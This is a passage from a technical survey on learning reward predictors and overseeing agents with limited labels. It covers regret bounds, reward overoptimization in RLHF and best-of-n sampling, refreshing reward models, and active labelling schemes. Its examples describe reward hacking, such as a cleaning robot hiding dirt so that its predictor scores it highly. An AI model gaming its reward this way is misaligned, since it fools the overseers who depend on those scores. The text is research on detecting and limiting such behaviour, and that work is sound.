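The lower bound applies to every learner, including neural networks, but it is hard to use for them. If each possible answer of a language model counts as a separate action, A is far larger than any label budget, and the bound only confirms that a learner with no way to generalize would fail. Efroni and colleagues also give a version for actions described by d numbers, where the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The minimum regret is then of order dT/√B, which implies about d²/ε² labels for an average loss of ε. If d is taken to be a network's parameter count, a million parameters and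 a loss of 0.1 would require about 10^14 labels. Christiano and colleagues' agents learned robotics tasks from 700 comparisons, so parameter count is clearly the wrong measure of a learned reward's complexity, and the theory does not supply a better one.

Kong and Yang's theorem has a similar gap. The reward functions for which they bound dim include linear functions, some simple extensions of them, and polynomials of limited degree. These use features fixed in advance, whereas a neural network learns its features from the data. The method also has to find the step on which plausible reward functions disagree most. This is manageable for linear functions, but designers using networks have to approximate it roughly, for example by measuring disagreement within a small ensemble. Kong and Yang leave tests with deep networks to future work.

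Reward-free exploration is the hardest part to carry over to a network that controls a robot from camera images or writes answers in ordinary language. The proof requires the predicted reward to be right wherever any policy might take the agent, and the exploration phase ensures this by covering the whole environment before anyone labels anything. No comparable guarantee exists for such a network. Its later policies can reach situations missing from the early episodes, where the predictor's errors have no proven limit.

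## How predictor error limits the trained policy

A neural network used as a reward predictor will be wrong about some of the episodes that training produces. The amount of true reward the agent loses as a result depends on which episodes the predictor gets wrong and how common training makes them.

### A guarantee from the largest error

Suppose the prediction f is within ε of the true reward R on every episode that any policy could produce. A policy's average predicted reward then differs from its average true reward by at most ε. Let π* be the policy with the highest true reward and π̂ the policy with the highest predicted reward.

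1. The true reward of π* is at most its predicted reward plus ε.
2. The predicted reward of π* is at most that of π̂, because no policy has a higher predicted reward than π̂.
3. The predicted reward of π̂ is at most its true reward plus ε.

Chaining the three steps gives

true reward of π* ≤ true reward of π̂ + 2ε

so the policy that is best under the predictor loses at most 2ε. If no prediction is off by more than 0.05, the loss is at most 0.1. It can come that close when the predictor underrates the best policy by 0.05 and overrates a worse one by the same amount.

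A bias shared by every episode doesn't change which policy ranks highest, so the loss is also at most the difference between the largest and smallest values of R − f.

For pass-or-fail rewards, the guarantee is nearly useless because a single misjudged episode makes ε equal to 1. Labels also can't establish that ε is small, since nobody can label every episode an agent might produce. Labels only provide an estimate of the average error on episodes the current policy produces.

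### Why a low average error guarantees much less

Suppose a cleaning robot sometimes hides dirt so well that the predictor scores the episode 1, while an inspector would score it 0. If this happens in 0.1% of episodes and the predictor is right about all the others, its average error is only 0.001.

Training then rewards hiding dirt as highly as real cleaning, and hiding dirt takes less work. An episode type that becomes C times as common contributes C times as much to the predictor's average error. If hiding dirt becomes 500 times as common and occurs in half of all episodes, the average error is 0.5, although the predictor has not changed. A policy that always hides dirt has a perfect predicted reward and a true reward of zero.

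Low training error does not guarantee low regret, as Lukas Fluri and colleagues wrote in the subtitle of a 2024 paper. Huang, Block and colleagues proved a limit of this kind for language models in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025). In their setting, an algorithm must produce a good answer to one prompt. It can sample answers from a base policy and score them with an imperfect reward model (the usual name for a reward predictor in work on language models), but it has no access to the true reward.

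The limit depends on a quantity called coverage. For each answer that a good policy gives, take the ratio of its probability under that policy to its probability under the base policy. Coverage, written C*, is the average of this ratio over the good policy's answers. A policy that always gives an answer which the base policy gives once in 500 tries has a coverage of 500. Huang and colleagues proved that for any algorithm and any achievable C* of at least 16, there is a case in which the algorithm falls short of a policy with coverage no greater than C* by at least

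¼ × √(C* × mean squared error)

With a mean squared error of 0.001, as in the robot example, and a C* of 500, the shortfall is at least 0.18. Sampling more answers can't remove it, because the missing information is about the true reward. Even with an error this small, the reward model can be completely wrong about answers that the base policy gives once in a thousand tries, so its scores may not show which of several rare answers is the good one. The theorem describes the worst case, and a typical reward model may cause a much smaller shortfall.

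### How long a flaw goes unlabelled

Labels from the current policy can reveal the robot's flaw, but how long this takes depends on how common the flaw is. If the flaw appears in 0.1% of episodes and 1% of episodes are labelled, the chance that an episode has both the flaw and a label is 0.001 × 0.01, so the first labelled case takes about 100,000 episodes on average. Once the flaw appears in half of all episodes, the average falls to about 200.

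In practice the share of episodes with the flaw rises gradually. Suppose it doubles with each batch of 1,000 episodes, ten of which have labels. By the end of the fourth batch, when the share is 0.8%, the chance that an inspector has seen the flaw in a labeled episode is only 14%. The chance is 73% by the end of the seventh batch, when the share is 6.4%, and 93% one batch later. So the inspector will probably find the flaw before it appears in most episodes, but probably not while it is rare.

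On average, the agent goes through 1/p flawed episodes before one is labelled, or 100 at this label rate, however common the flaw is. If each flawed episode lowers the reward by one point, the agent loses about 100 points before anyone sees the problem, a small loss in a run of a million episodes. Fixing the predictor takes longer than finding the flaw, since one low score among thousands of labels may barely change a neural network.

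Continued labelling is good at catching flaws that training amplifies, because they do little damage until they become common, but it is bad at catching rare, severe failures. Suppose a medical advice system recommends a dangerous combination of drugs once in a million answers, and the designers count this as 100,000 times worse than an ordinary bad answer. By that measure, these failures are as harmful overall as giving an ordinary bad answer one time in ten. Yet a million answers would contain only about one such failure, with a 1% chance of being labelled. If the predictor scores the failure like any other answer, training doesn't favour it, so it is unlikely to become more common and easier to catch.

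Uniform labelling also tends to miss good behaviour that the predictor underrates. If the predictor scores an excellent cleaning method 0, training makes the robot use it less often, so each further label is less likely to fall on it. Behaviour that the predictor overrates, by contrast, becomes more common and so receives more labels.

### The overoptimization curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how true reward changes as a policy trains against an imperfect predictor. Human labels for so many measurements would have been too expensive, so the OpenAI team treated the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward, and called it the "gold" reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The team trained smaller reward models, with 3 million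 to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.

They then optimized a language model against each small reward model in two ways: reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With both methods, the gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the predicted reward kept rising.

To measure how far optimization had moved the policy, they used the KL divergence from the initial policy. This is the average, over the new policy's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each answer has become, so it is a logarithmic relative of the factor C. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward closely followed two formulas:

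best-of-n: gold reward = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (α − β × log d)

α measures how quickly the gold reward improves at first, β measures how strongly overoptimization reduces it, and both depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, then found that it also fit data for n up to 60,000.

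If predicted reward were true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high predictions would partly select for noise but would never make the true reward fall. If the true reward and the noise had equal variances, for example, an answer that scored two points above average would on average be one point better than average. The decline in the curves therefore requires another kind of error, which Gao and colleagues attribute mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. A reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true of every answer in its training data, and keep rewarding length when it no longer improves the answer.

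To test how the number of labels matters, the team fixed the reward model at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization, although the coefficients changed less regularly than they did with reward-model size. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Larger models did not need many fewer comparisons to pass this threshold, but the team warns that this finding contradicted some of its other internal results. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold reward, while using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially.

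The figure of 2,000 is specific to that setup. Christiano and colleagues' agents had already learned robotics tasks from 700 human comparisons. More generally, a policy can be optimized only a little against a slightly informative reward model before true reward falls.

Surprisingly, policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold reward at almost the same KL divergence, although two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend. The models were too weak to manipulate their reward deliberately, and Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

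### Best-of-n with fewer labels

Best-of-n sampling shows how selection amplifies an error. If a reward model is wrong only about the 5% of answers it scores highest, a random answer has a 5% chance of being one of them, while the highest-scoring of 50 random answers has a 92% chance.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) repeated the gold-reward design with open models. They trained small reward models on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either correct labels or a quarter of the labels corrupted. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They use "reward hacking" to mean that true reward first rises and then falls as n grows. This pattern was more apparent with less training data and with corrupted labels.

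This is weaker support for Gao and colleagues' finding than it seems. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that the errors of a reward model with more data may appear early, so that true reward falls from the start. By their definition, such a run contains no hacking because true reward never rose first, even though the reward model was useless for choosing answers. The amount of hacking is therefore a poor measure of a reward model's quality unless it is reported alongside the highest true reward reached.

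Khalaf and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any true reward function, true reward has at most one turning point as n increases. The theorem can't be right as stated. Suppose answers are good only if their predicted score is in the top 1% or between the 50th and 80th percentiles. The selected answer is then good 31% of the time with n = 1, 42% with n = 3, 18% with n = 15 and 63% with n = 100, so the curve turns twice. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if true reward changes direction at most once as the predicted score rises. In some experimental runs, true reward stayed flat or fell and then suddenly rose at large n. A developer who stops increasing n at the first decline may therefore stop too soon.

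### What refreshing the reward model achieves

All these experiments kept the reward model fixed while the policy moved away from its training data. The 2017 Pong agent that produced endless rallies had the same problem, because its predictor had received no labels on later play. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate what periodic retraining would gain. If a run covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold reward should rise by

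β × d × log k

Going from one stage to two would then help as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. This estimate assumes that every new reward model has the same α and β, and that the total distance is the sum of the distances covered in each stage.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model on a reward learned from human judgements. In each round, a large reward model standing in for human labellers compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The team trained a new small reward model and then optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps.

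With a single round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. After four rounds, it stayed positive at such divergences if each round restarted the policy from the original model. The gap between predicted and gold reward narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

Part of this improvement could come from having more labels, since pooling all four rounds provides four times as many comparisons as a single round. But a variant that trained each reward model only on the latest round's comparisons, so that the amount of data never grew, also avoided the collapse. Pooling all the comparisons worked even better, so old labels remain useful after the policy has changed.

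New labels did not reliably fix a policy that had already gone wrong. When each round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the last two rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the long optimization, which had made the policy's answers less varied. Moving the policy only part of the way towards each newly trained version gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs.

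Recent work shows how a fixed reward can go wrong. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives an example in which a reward model accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained a language model on a reward inferred from expert demonstrations. They point out that a reward fitted only to the initial policy's answers can keep crediting features that no longer separate the model's answers from the experts'. Their standard method therefore keeps refitting the reward to recent answers.

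Refitting the predictor can also make the policy worse. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) continually updated a reward model while training a small language model. With simple updates, the reward model's accuracy soon fell towards chance, and the policy did worse than one trained on a frozen reward model. Adding techniques to balance the updates stabilized training and produced better policies than freezing the reward model did. A developer who refits a predictor should therefore keep checking its accuracy on held-out labels.

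### Which errors matter to a policy gradient

The 2ε bound treats all errors as equally bad, and so does average error. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* classifies them instead by their effect on policy-gradient training. Its theory starts from how quickly training raises the score that determines an answer's probability. When answers share no features, this rate is

probability of the answer × (its predicted reward − the policy's average predicted reward)

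Training makes an answer less likely if its predicted reward is below average and more likely if it is above average. The increase is slow if the policy rarely gives that answer. The classification follows from these two facts.

| Predictor's error | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| A bad answer scores higher than the best one | Harmful: the policy can learn the bad answer |
| A bad answer scores above average but below the best one, and is more likely than the best one at the start | Harmful: the policy can stall on the bad answer |
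| The wrong score is below the initial average predicted reward | Usually harmless, unless the answer is actually the best one |
| The answer is very unlikely at the start | Harmless over a limited amount of training |
| A mediocre answer scores low, and is more likely than the best one at the start | Helpful: the policy avoids stalling on the mediocre answer |

Surprisingly, a predictor error can help training. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 10%, and every other answer has a reward of −1. The average reward is about −0.82. By the formula, training reinforces the mediocre answer about 90 times as strongly as the best one, because it is a hundred times as likely and its reward is only slightly lower. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and the average reward approaches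 0.8. The best answer is then only 0.2 above average and even rarer than before, so progress nearly stops.

If the predictor wrongly scores the mediocre answer −1, training leads directly to the best answer. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. An experiment with a small language model showed a similar effect. Each answer had to satisfy two constraints, one of which was initially much easier for the model than the other. Giving half the reward for each constraint could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only answers that met both could teach it both.

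The entry on unlikely answers doesn't cover the robot's flaw, which initially appeared in 0.1% of episodes. The proof applies to a fixed amount of training, and the initial probability it allows shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. For an error of size 1, answer features of length 1 and one unit of the paper's training time, the proof guarantees that the wrong score changes the final policy by less than 1% only if the answer's initial probability is below about one in a million, far lower than the flaw's 0.1%.

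The theory also covers only a simple policy that answers a single prompt and is trained with exact gradients. To test the theory's practical value, the team trained four language models against each of 13 reward models. The usual measure of a reward model is how often it ranks a better answer above a worse one. The team compared this with a version that ignores errors that are harmless according to the theory. The new version usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. A developer therefore can't yet rely on either measure to choose a reward model without training a policy and labelling some of its outputs.

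### What the remedies cost

Fresh labels are the only remedy that provides new information about the true reward, but they take overseers' time. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, describes repeated rounds of labelling and retraining as effective but expensive and slow. Repeated rounds also require more computation. Wolf and colleagues' most reliable recipe restarted the policy in every round, so four rounds required four full training runs, and the first three policies were used only to produce answers for labelling. Each reward model also takes longer to train than the one before because the labels are pooled.

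Some methods try to avoid these costs by updating the reward model without new labels. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) does so with groups of answers from the current policy. Like pseudo-labels, such updates can extend what the reward model has already learned, but they contain no new observations of the true reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) stays closer to the semi-supervised scheme. At every iteration, it recalibrates a predictor on the data that has human feedback, then scores the rest with that predictor.

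Limiting how far the policy can change requires no labels, but it restricts good changes along with bad ones. If no behaviour may become more than ten times as common, one that starts at 0.1% can't exceed 1%, whether it is a flaw or an excellent method. The usual limit is a softer one, a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty did not improve the gold reward the policy achieved at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy stop changing sooner, much as ending training early would, although they note that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

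Deciding where the policy should stop also takes labels. Khalaf and colleagues propose a one-time calibration that estimates the best n from a sample of answers with both true and predicted rewards. This uses labels efficiently if the sample includes enough high-scoring answers, because the estimate depends on them. Their method searches for a single turning point, so it can fail on curves with several.

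A limit on each round does not necessarily limit the whole run. Many training methods measure the penalty from a recent version of the policy and update this reference as training proceeds. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), which analyses image-generating models, shows that if the reward is fixed and each round reaches its optimum, the pull towards high predicted reward grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Suppose outputs with the flaw score one point above all others and the penalty has a weight of 1. One round then multiplies the odds of the flaw by about 2.7. If 0.1% of outputs have the flaw at the start, a fixed reference lets that share rise to 0.27% and stay there, but with a reference that moves after each round, the share passes one half in the seventh round.

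Pessimism lowers the predicted reward wherever the predictor is uncertain, so the policy favours behaviour whose value is well established. It may therefore avoid behaviour that is good but unfamiliar. One version trains several reward models and uses the lowest of their scores, which takes more memory and computation than running a single model. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, taking the lowest score from the reward models of successive rounds worked much better with models of 160 million parameters than with models of 70 million, and the larger models came close to the result of pooling all the labels. Like the ensemble that filtered pseudo-labels, this method fails if all the models make the same error.

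Huang and colleagues' version needs only one reward model. It penalizes the average ratio by which answers become more likely, whereas the KL penalty uses the average logarithm of that ratio. Suppose the robot's policy goes from exploiting the flaw in 0.1% of episodes to exploiting it in half. The KL divergence is 2.8, while the average ratio is about 250, so the ratio penalty rises much more when a rare behavior becomes common. Huang and colleagues proved that their method achieves the best reward possible in their setting, up to constant factors, and that sampling more answers doesn't make it worse. On grade-school mathematics problems, it avoided the decline that best-of-n showed. A developer still has to choose the strength of the penalty, and if it is too strong, the policy misses improvements that the reward model had judged correctly.

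Limits on policy change and fresh labels work better together, because a policy that changes more slowly gives inspectors more time to find a flaw. In the earlier example, the flaw's share doubled every 1,000 episodes, and the chance that an inspector had seen it reached 73% when the share was 6.4%. If the share doubles every 10,000 episodes instead, the chance reaches 78% when the share is 0.8%. Finding the flaw at this lower share takes 40,000 episodes and 400 labels, compared with 7,000 and 70 in the earlier example.

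## Choosing which episodes to label

Under uniform labelling, most labels fall on ordinary episodes that the predictor already scores correctly. Active labelling is meant to make the same number of labels more useful by choosing which episodes receive them. Designers who want to measure the current policy need labels wherever the predictor makes large errors, but those who want to improve the next policy need labels that could change what it does. Suppose a cleaning robot has to cross the same corridor in every episode, and the predictor badly misjudges the reward for crossing it. Labelling the crossing would correct the estimate of the robot's average reward, but it wouldn't help the robot choose between cleaning methods.

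### The best rule for measuring a policy

The corrected estimate still works when episodes have different chances of a label, as long as the designers know every chance and none is zero. Each episode's own chance, π, then takes the place of p in the formula. Let e² be the expected squared prediction error of an episode, given everything visible before labelling. Then

variance of the corrected estimate = [ Var(R) + average of e² × (1/π − 1) ] / N

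The labelling rule affects only the average of e²/π, and the budget fixes the average of π at the label rate p. Raising an episode's chance by a small amount δ lowers its e²/π by about δ × e²/π². If this saving were larger for one kind of episode than for another, moving some labels to the first kind would reduce the variance. Under the best rule the savings are therefore equal, which means that e²/π² is the same for every episode and

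π is proportional to √e²

An episode with 25 times the expected squared error of another should be five times as likely to get a label. If the formula gives some episodes a probability above 1, the designers label all of them and use the same formula to divide the remaining budget among the others.

For example, suppose 90% of episodes are routine, with an expected squared error of 0.02, and 10% are novel, with an expected squared error of 0.5. If rewards are pass-or-fail, the predictor is wrong about one in fifty routine episodes and half of the novel ones. When the label rate is small, the variance is roughly a leading term divided by the number of labels. The table gives this term for several rules at an overall label rate of 1%.

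| Labelling rule | Chance, routine | Chance, novel | Leading term | Labels needed to match 100 uniform ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 1% | 0.068 | 100 |
| Best rule (√e²) | 0.71% | 3.57% | 0.039 | 58 |
| Proportional to e² itself | 0.29% | 7.35% | 0.068 | 100 |
| Best rule with the two scores swapped | 1.09% | 0.22% | 0.247 | 363 |
| Half uniform, half best rule | 0.86% | 2.29% | 0.043 | 63 |
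| Half uniform, half swapped | 1.04% | 0.61% | 0.099 | 146 |

The best rule needs 42% fewer labels than uniform labelling, but with its scores reversed it needs more than three times as many. The predictor's worst errors are then on episodes that rarely get a label, and each one that does counts 460 times. Mixing in uniform labels limits this risk. An equal mixture gives up little when the scores are right, and it can never more than double the leading term of uniform labelling, because no episode's chance of being labelled falls below half the uniform rate.

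The third row shows that labelling can favour uncertain episodes too strongly. Labelling in proportion to e² makes e²/π the same for every episode, so the leading term always equals its value under uniform labelling. Labelling only the most uncertain episodes is worse still, because the rest can never be labelled and their errors never enter the correction.

### Active statistical inference

Designers don't know e², so they have to estimate it. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) derive the square-root rule for the corrected estimate and turn it into a practical method. For numerical outcomes, they train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error. For yes-or-no outcomes, they use twice the smaller of the two predicted probabilities as an uncertainty score, so a prediction of 50% scores 1 and a prediction of 98% scores 0.04. They label in proportion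 to the score and mix in some uniform labelling.

The yes-or-no score is steeper than the theory recommends. If the predicted probabilities are accurate and the model predicts the likelier outcome, the smaller probability is the chance of an error, which equals e², whereas the theory recommends using the square root of e². Used alone with a small budget, this score would do no better than uniform labelling. The uniform share corrects this and also provides insurance. In the example above, an equal mixture of uniform labelling and labelling in proportion to e² has a leading term of 0.040, almost the best possible.

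In a survey about the political messaging of Joe Biden and Donald Trump after the 2020 US election, the method needed about 25% fewer labels than uniform labelling with the same predictor. It needed 20% to 25% fewer in a study of protein structure and over 60% fewer in an analysis of age and income in Californian census data. The census study estimated the slope of a regression line, which depends heavily on people of unusual age, so the method also labelled those people more often. Zrnic and Candès report savings of 70% to 85% relative to methods that use no predictions, but those figures include the benefit of the predictor. For a designer who already uses the corrected estimate on pass-or-fail rewards, the survey's 25% is the closest guide.

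All these figures come from predictors with plenty of training data. When Zrnic and Candès trained the survey predictor on only ten responses, active labelling could do worse than uniform labelling. Refitting the predictor after every hundred new responses fixed this, and active labelling then needed 30% to 35% fewer labels than uniform labelling.

In *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, Sfyraki and Wang (2026) ran the published code on the same survey, varying the amount of uniform labelling. Purely uniform labelling gave slightly narrower confidence intervals than the equal mixture that the original method uses by default. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, its intervals were about as narrow and often narrower.

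Much of the 30% to 35% saving in the original refitting experiment may come from a better predictor rather than from the choice of labels, which would help reconcile the two results. In that experiment, the uniform method kept the predictor trained on ten responses, while the active method's predictor improved throughout. Sfyraki and Wang changed only the labelling rule. This explanation doesn't apply to the earlier 25% saving, where both methods used the same well-trained predictor.

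Sfyraki and Wang also prove that a rule that sets the probability of labeling each episode before the episode is observed learns to label at the highest rate the budget allows. This is expected because more labels always reduce the variance. The result does not establish whether a rule that uses information from the episode can do better.

### Guarding against bad uncertainty scores

An equal mixture is a guess at how much to trust the scores. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) use data to decide how much to trust them. They first label every case during a burn-in period and use these labels to learn where the predictor errs. They then consider a range of rules from the original active one to the uniform one, and pick the rule with the lowest estimated variance.

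The estimate of where the predictor errs may be poor, particularly after a short burn-in. The method therefore assumes the estimate could be off by up to some limit, and picks the labelling rule that does best in the worst case within that limit. The rule is close to uniform labelling when there is little burn-in data, and increasingly favours episodes with high estimated error as the burn-in grows.

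How one moves between the two extremes also matters. On the survey data, a geometric path worked best of three options. It raises the original chances to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales them to fit the budget. It may have worked best partly because a power of one half turns a rule proportional to e² into the best rule.

Li and colleagues also tested three text-annotation tasks, such as estimating how many news headlines contain misinformation. They used the language model GPT-4o to make the predictions and took the uncertainty scores from its stated confidence. Stated confidence is often too high, so some wrong answers had very little chance of being labelled, and ordinary active labelling often gave wide intervals. The robust method was essentially never worse than either alternative, but its formal guarantee holds only for large samples and requires accurate estimates of the predictor's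 errors. The burn-in labels also count towards the budget, and Li and colleagues warn that a badly chosen limit can make the rule too active or too uniform.

OPAL, which Ma and Candès (2026) introduced in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, learns a smooth curve that converts each uncertainty score into a probability of labelling. The curve can be flatter or steeper in different places, so it can correct a score that is on the wrong scale. Finding the best curve is a convex optimization problem, so standard algorithms can solve it reliably. On a set of chest X-rays, OPAL was as precise as using nearly three times as many labels without predictions, and it beat both uniform labelling and labelling in proportion to uncertainty.

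OPAL also adapts the rule to the quantity the designers want to estimate. The X-ray study compared how common an enlarged heart is in patients over and under 40, so errors in the smaller group mattered more. The same would be true when comparing a robot's pass rates on carpets and hard floors. If 10% of episodes take place on hard floors, and the pass rates and errors are similar on both, each hard-floor episode should be nine times as likely to be labeled as each carpet episode, which gives the two floors equal numbers of labels. To estimate the robot's overall pass rate, the designers would instead give every episode the same chance of a label.

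### From measurement to learning

The derivation of the square-root rule also applies to a single policy-gradient update. An episode's correction multiplies s, the direction that makes the episode more likely, so labelling episodes in proportion to √e² times the length of s gives the least noisy update. An episode that would barely change the policy then needs few labels, even if the predictor is often wrong about it.

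That rule reduces the noise in the current update, but it doesn't necessarily improve the predictor or later policies. Part of e² may be due to chance. If an episode's reward is a coin flip given its visible record, e² stays high no matter how many labels the predictor learns from. Labeling such episodes is useful for measuring a policy, because their rewards vary and only labels can show how they turned out, but it doesn't help train the predictor, which has nothing more to learn from them.

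### Labels that can change a decision

In active reinforcement learning, an agent incurs a penalty each time it observes its reward, so it needs to estimate how much a label will improve its later behaviour. Suppose the cleaning robot knows that its usual method earns 0.6 per episode. A new method earns either 0.8 or 0.2 with equal probability, an average of 0.5, so the robot would not choose it without more information. If one label could reveal which value is correct, there would be a 50% chance that the robot would switch and gain 0.2 per episode. The label is therefore worth an average of 0.1 for each remaining episode, or 100 over a thousand episodes. If the new method earned either 0.55 or 0.45 instead, the robot would still be uncertain, but the label would be worth nothing because neither answer would make it switch.

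Krueger and colleagues turn this value into a number of labels for each action in each situation:

number of labels = k × (episodes remaining) × (value of knowing the reward) / (price of a label)

where k sets how eager the agent is to ask. The difficult part is the value. Their greedy estimate is the gain that the agent, with its current beliefs, would expect from learning one more reward. This can be zero for every reward separately when several of them together would change the decision. Suppose one route is worth 5.5 in total and another has ten steps, each worth 1 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 0. The second route seems worth 4. Learning that one of its steps is worth 1 raises that only to 4.6, so no single label would change the robot's choice. Yet the second route is really the better one about one time in six.

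A second estimate avoids this problem by comparing an agent that knows every reward with an agent that knows all but one. It gives each of the ten steps some value, because the one unknown reward can determine which option is best when the options are close. It can also lead to too many labels, because it assumes that the agent will eventually learn all the other rewards.

*Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) illustrates the same point with two small environments. In Late Fork, the agent walks through a series of states with only one available action and reaches a choice at the end. It should request labels only at that choice, because it collects the earlier rewards whatever it does. In Early Fork, the choice comes first and each option leads into its own series of states. Every reward after the choice counts towards one option or the other,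 so all of them are worth observing. An agent that chose its queries by uncertainty alone would treat the two environments alike.

Standard exploration methods fail when each label carries a penalty. Optimistic algorithms such as UCB plan as if every uncertain reward were as high as it plausibly could be. Thompson sampling draws one plausible set of rewards at random and plans as if it were true. Both treat the rewards as known when planning, so a label would only add a penalty and the agent never requests one. Ordinary Q-learning also fails, because an action with a label is always worth less than the same action without one, by exactly the penalty.

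Schulze and Evans treat the agent's beliefs as part of its state and search through simulated futures in which those beliefs change. In principle, this leads to the best possible behaviour given unlimited simulation, but the agent in their first version requested labels far too rarely. A simulated label appears useful only if later actions in the simulation take it into account, and the component that chose those actions could learn only from labels the agent had obtained outside the simulation. Letting that component learn within each simulation fixed much of the problem. The improved algorithm was nearly optimal in small environments and beat Q-learning with hand-made rules for requesting labels in larger ones. All of these environments had states that the agent could list in a table, and Schulze and Evans found obstacles to scaling the method further.

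Information-directed reward learning, which David Lindner and colleagues proposed in 2021, applies the idea to a learned reward predictor. The learner keeps a probability distribution over reward functions and a set of candidate policies that could each still be the best. It finds the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain, then asks the question whose answer should reduce that uncertainty most. If both policies collect a reward equally often, that reward cancels out of the difference, so the learner ignores the corridor before a late fork without a special rule. The learner can ask for scores or comparisons. The method needs reasonable probabilities from the learner and a set of candidates that includes the true best policy or one close to it. Both are harder to ensure with a neural network than with a simple reward model.

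### When the model's own answers mislead it

The most detailed recent test of active labelling used language models trained by RLVR with majority answers as pseudo-labels. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first examined why training on majority answers collapses. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 in three ways: with the correct answers, with the majority answers, and with the majority answers after removing problems the majority got wrong.

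With majority answers alone, accuracy rose for a while and then fell sharply. The share of correct majority answers was already falling before the collapse, as training rewarded wrong answers and made them more common. Removing the wrong majority answers kept training stable, which shows that wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. But removing them isn't a usable method, because identifying them requires the correct answers.

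The next question was which wrong majorities are most worth correcting. GRPO converts the rewards for a group of attempts into advantages, by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Wang and colleagues compare the list of advantages A that follows from the correct answer with the list Ã that follows from the majority answer:

corrective advantage gap = √( sum over the attempts of (A − Ã)² )

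With eight attempts, the gap takes values such as these:

| Eight attempts at a problem | Gap |
|---|---|
| The majority answer is correct | 0 |
| The majority is wrong and no attempt is correct | 2.83 |
| Four agree on a wrong answer, one is correct, three give other wrong answers | 4.70 |
| Five agree on a wrong answer, three are correct | 5.66 |
| Seven agree on a wrong answer, one is correct | 5.66 |

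The last two rows have the largest possible gap because the majority answer rewards exactly the attempts it should penalize. In the second row, every attempt has a true reward of 0, so even with the correct answer there is no attempt to reinforce. A label there would only stop the harm, and leaving the problem out of training would do the same without using a label.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a larger gap lowers the upper limit on how closely the directions of the two updates can agree. If the attempts would move the model equally far in unrelated directions, the limit is exact and the largest gap reverses the update. If the attempts are less evenly spread, the limit can be loose. For example, when the largest relevant eigenvalue is ten times the smallest, a gap of 4.70 still allows a cosine of 0.64 between the updates, which would be substantial agreement.

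In an experiment that computed the gap from the correct answers, using the gap to choose which problems to label gave the largest improvement of the rules tested. The other rules, including random choice, also picked only from problems where the majority answer was wrong, but the models trained with them still collapsed.

### CARE's two classifiers

A developer can't compute the gap without the correct answer, so Wang and colleagues built CARE, a method that predicts the gap. For each problem, CARE uses the model's internal activations, the lengths of the model's attempts, the share of attempts that contain a usable answer, and how the attempts split between different answers. Two small neural networks then use these inputs to sort the problems.

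1. The first estimates the probability that the majority answer is correct. CARE keeps the most reliable problems, 25% of them for most of the models, and trains on their majority answers. It gives each one a weight equal to the estimated probability.
2. For the other problems, the second network estimates how many of the attempts outside the majority are correct. This number and the size of the majority determine the gap.
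3. CARE requests correct answers for the problems with the largest expected gaps until it has used the budget.
4. It leaves the remaining problems out of that update and retrains both networks on the new labels.

At a label budget of 20%, CARE therefore typically uses trusted majority answers for 25% of the problems in a batch and correct answers for 20%, and discards the other 55%. TraPO also selects which majority answers to trust, but it starts from a fixed set of labelled problems, whereas CARE also chooses which problems to label.

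The training set had 17,398 mathematics problems, and each model went through it twice. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests. Every method except those in the first and last rows labelled 20% of the problems in each batch, and all of these except CARE used majority answers for the rest.

| Method | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
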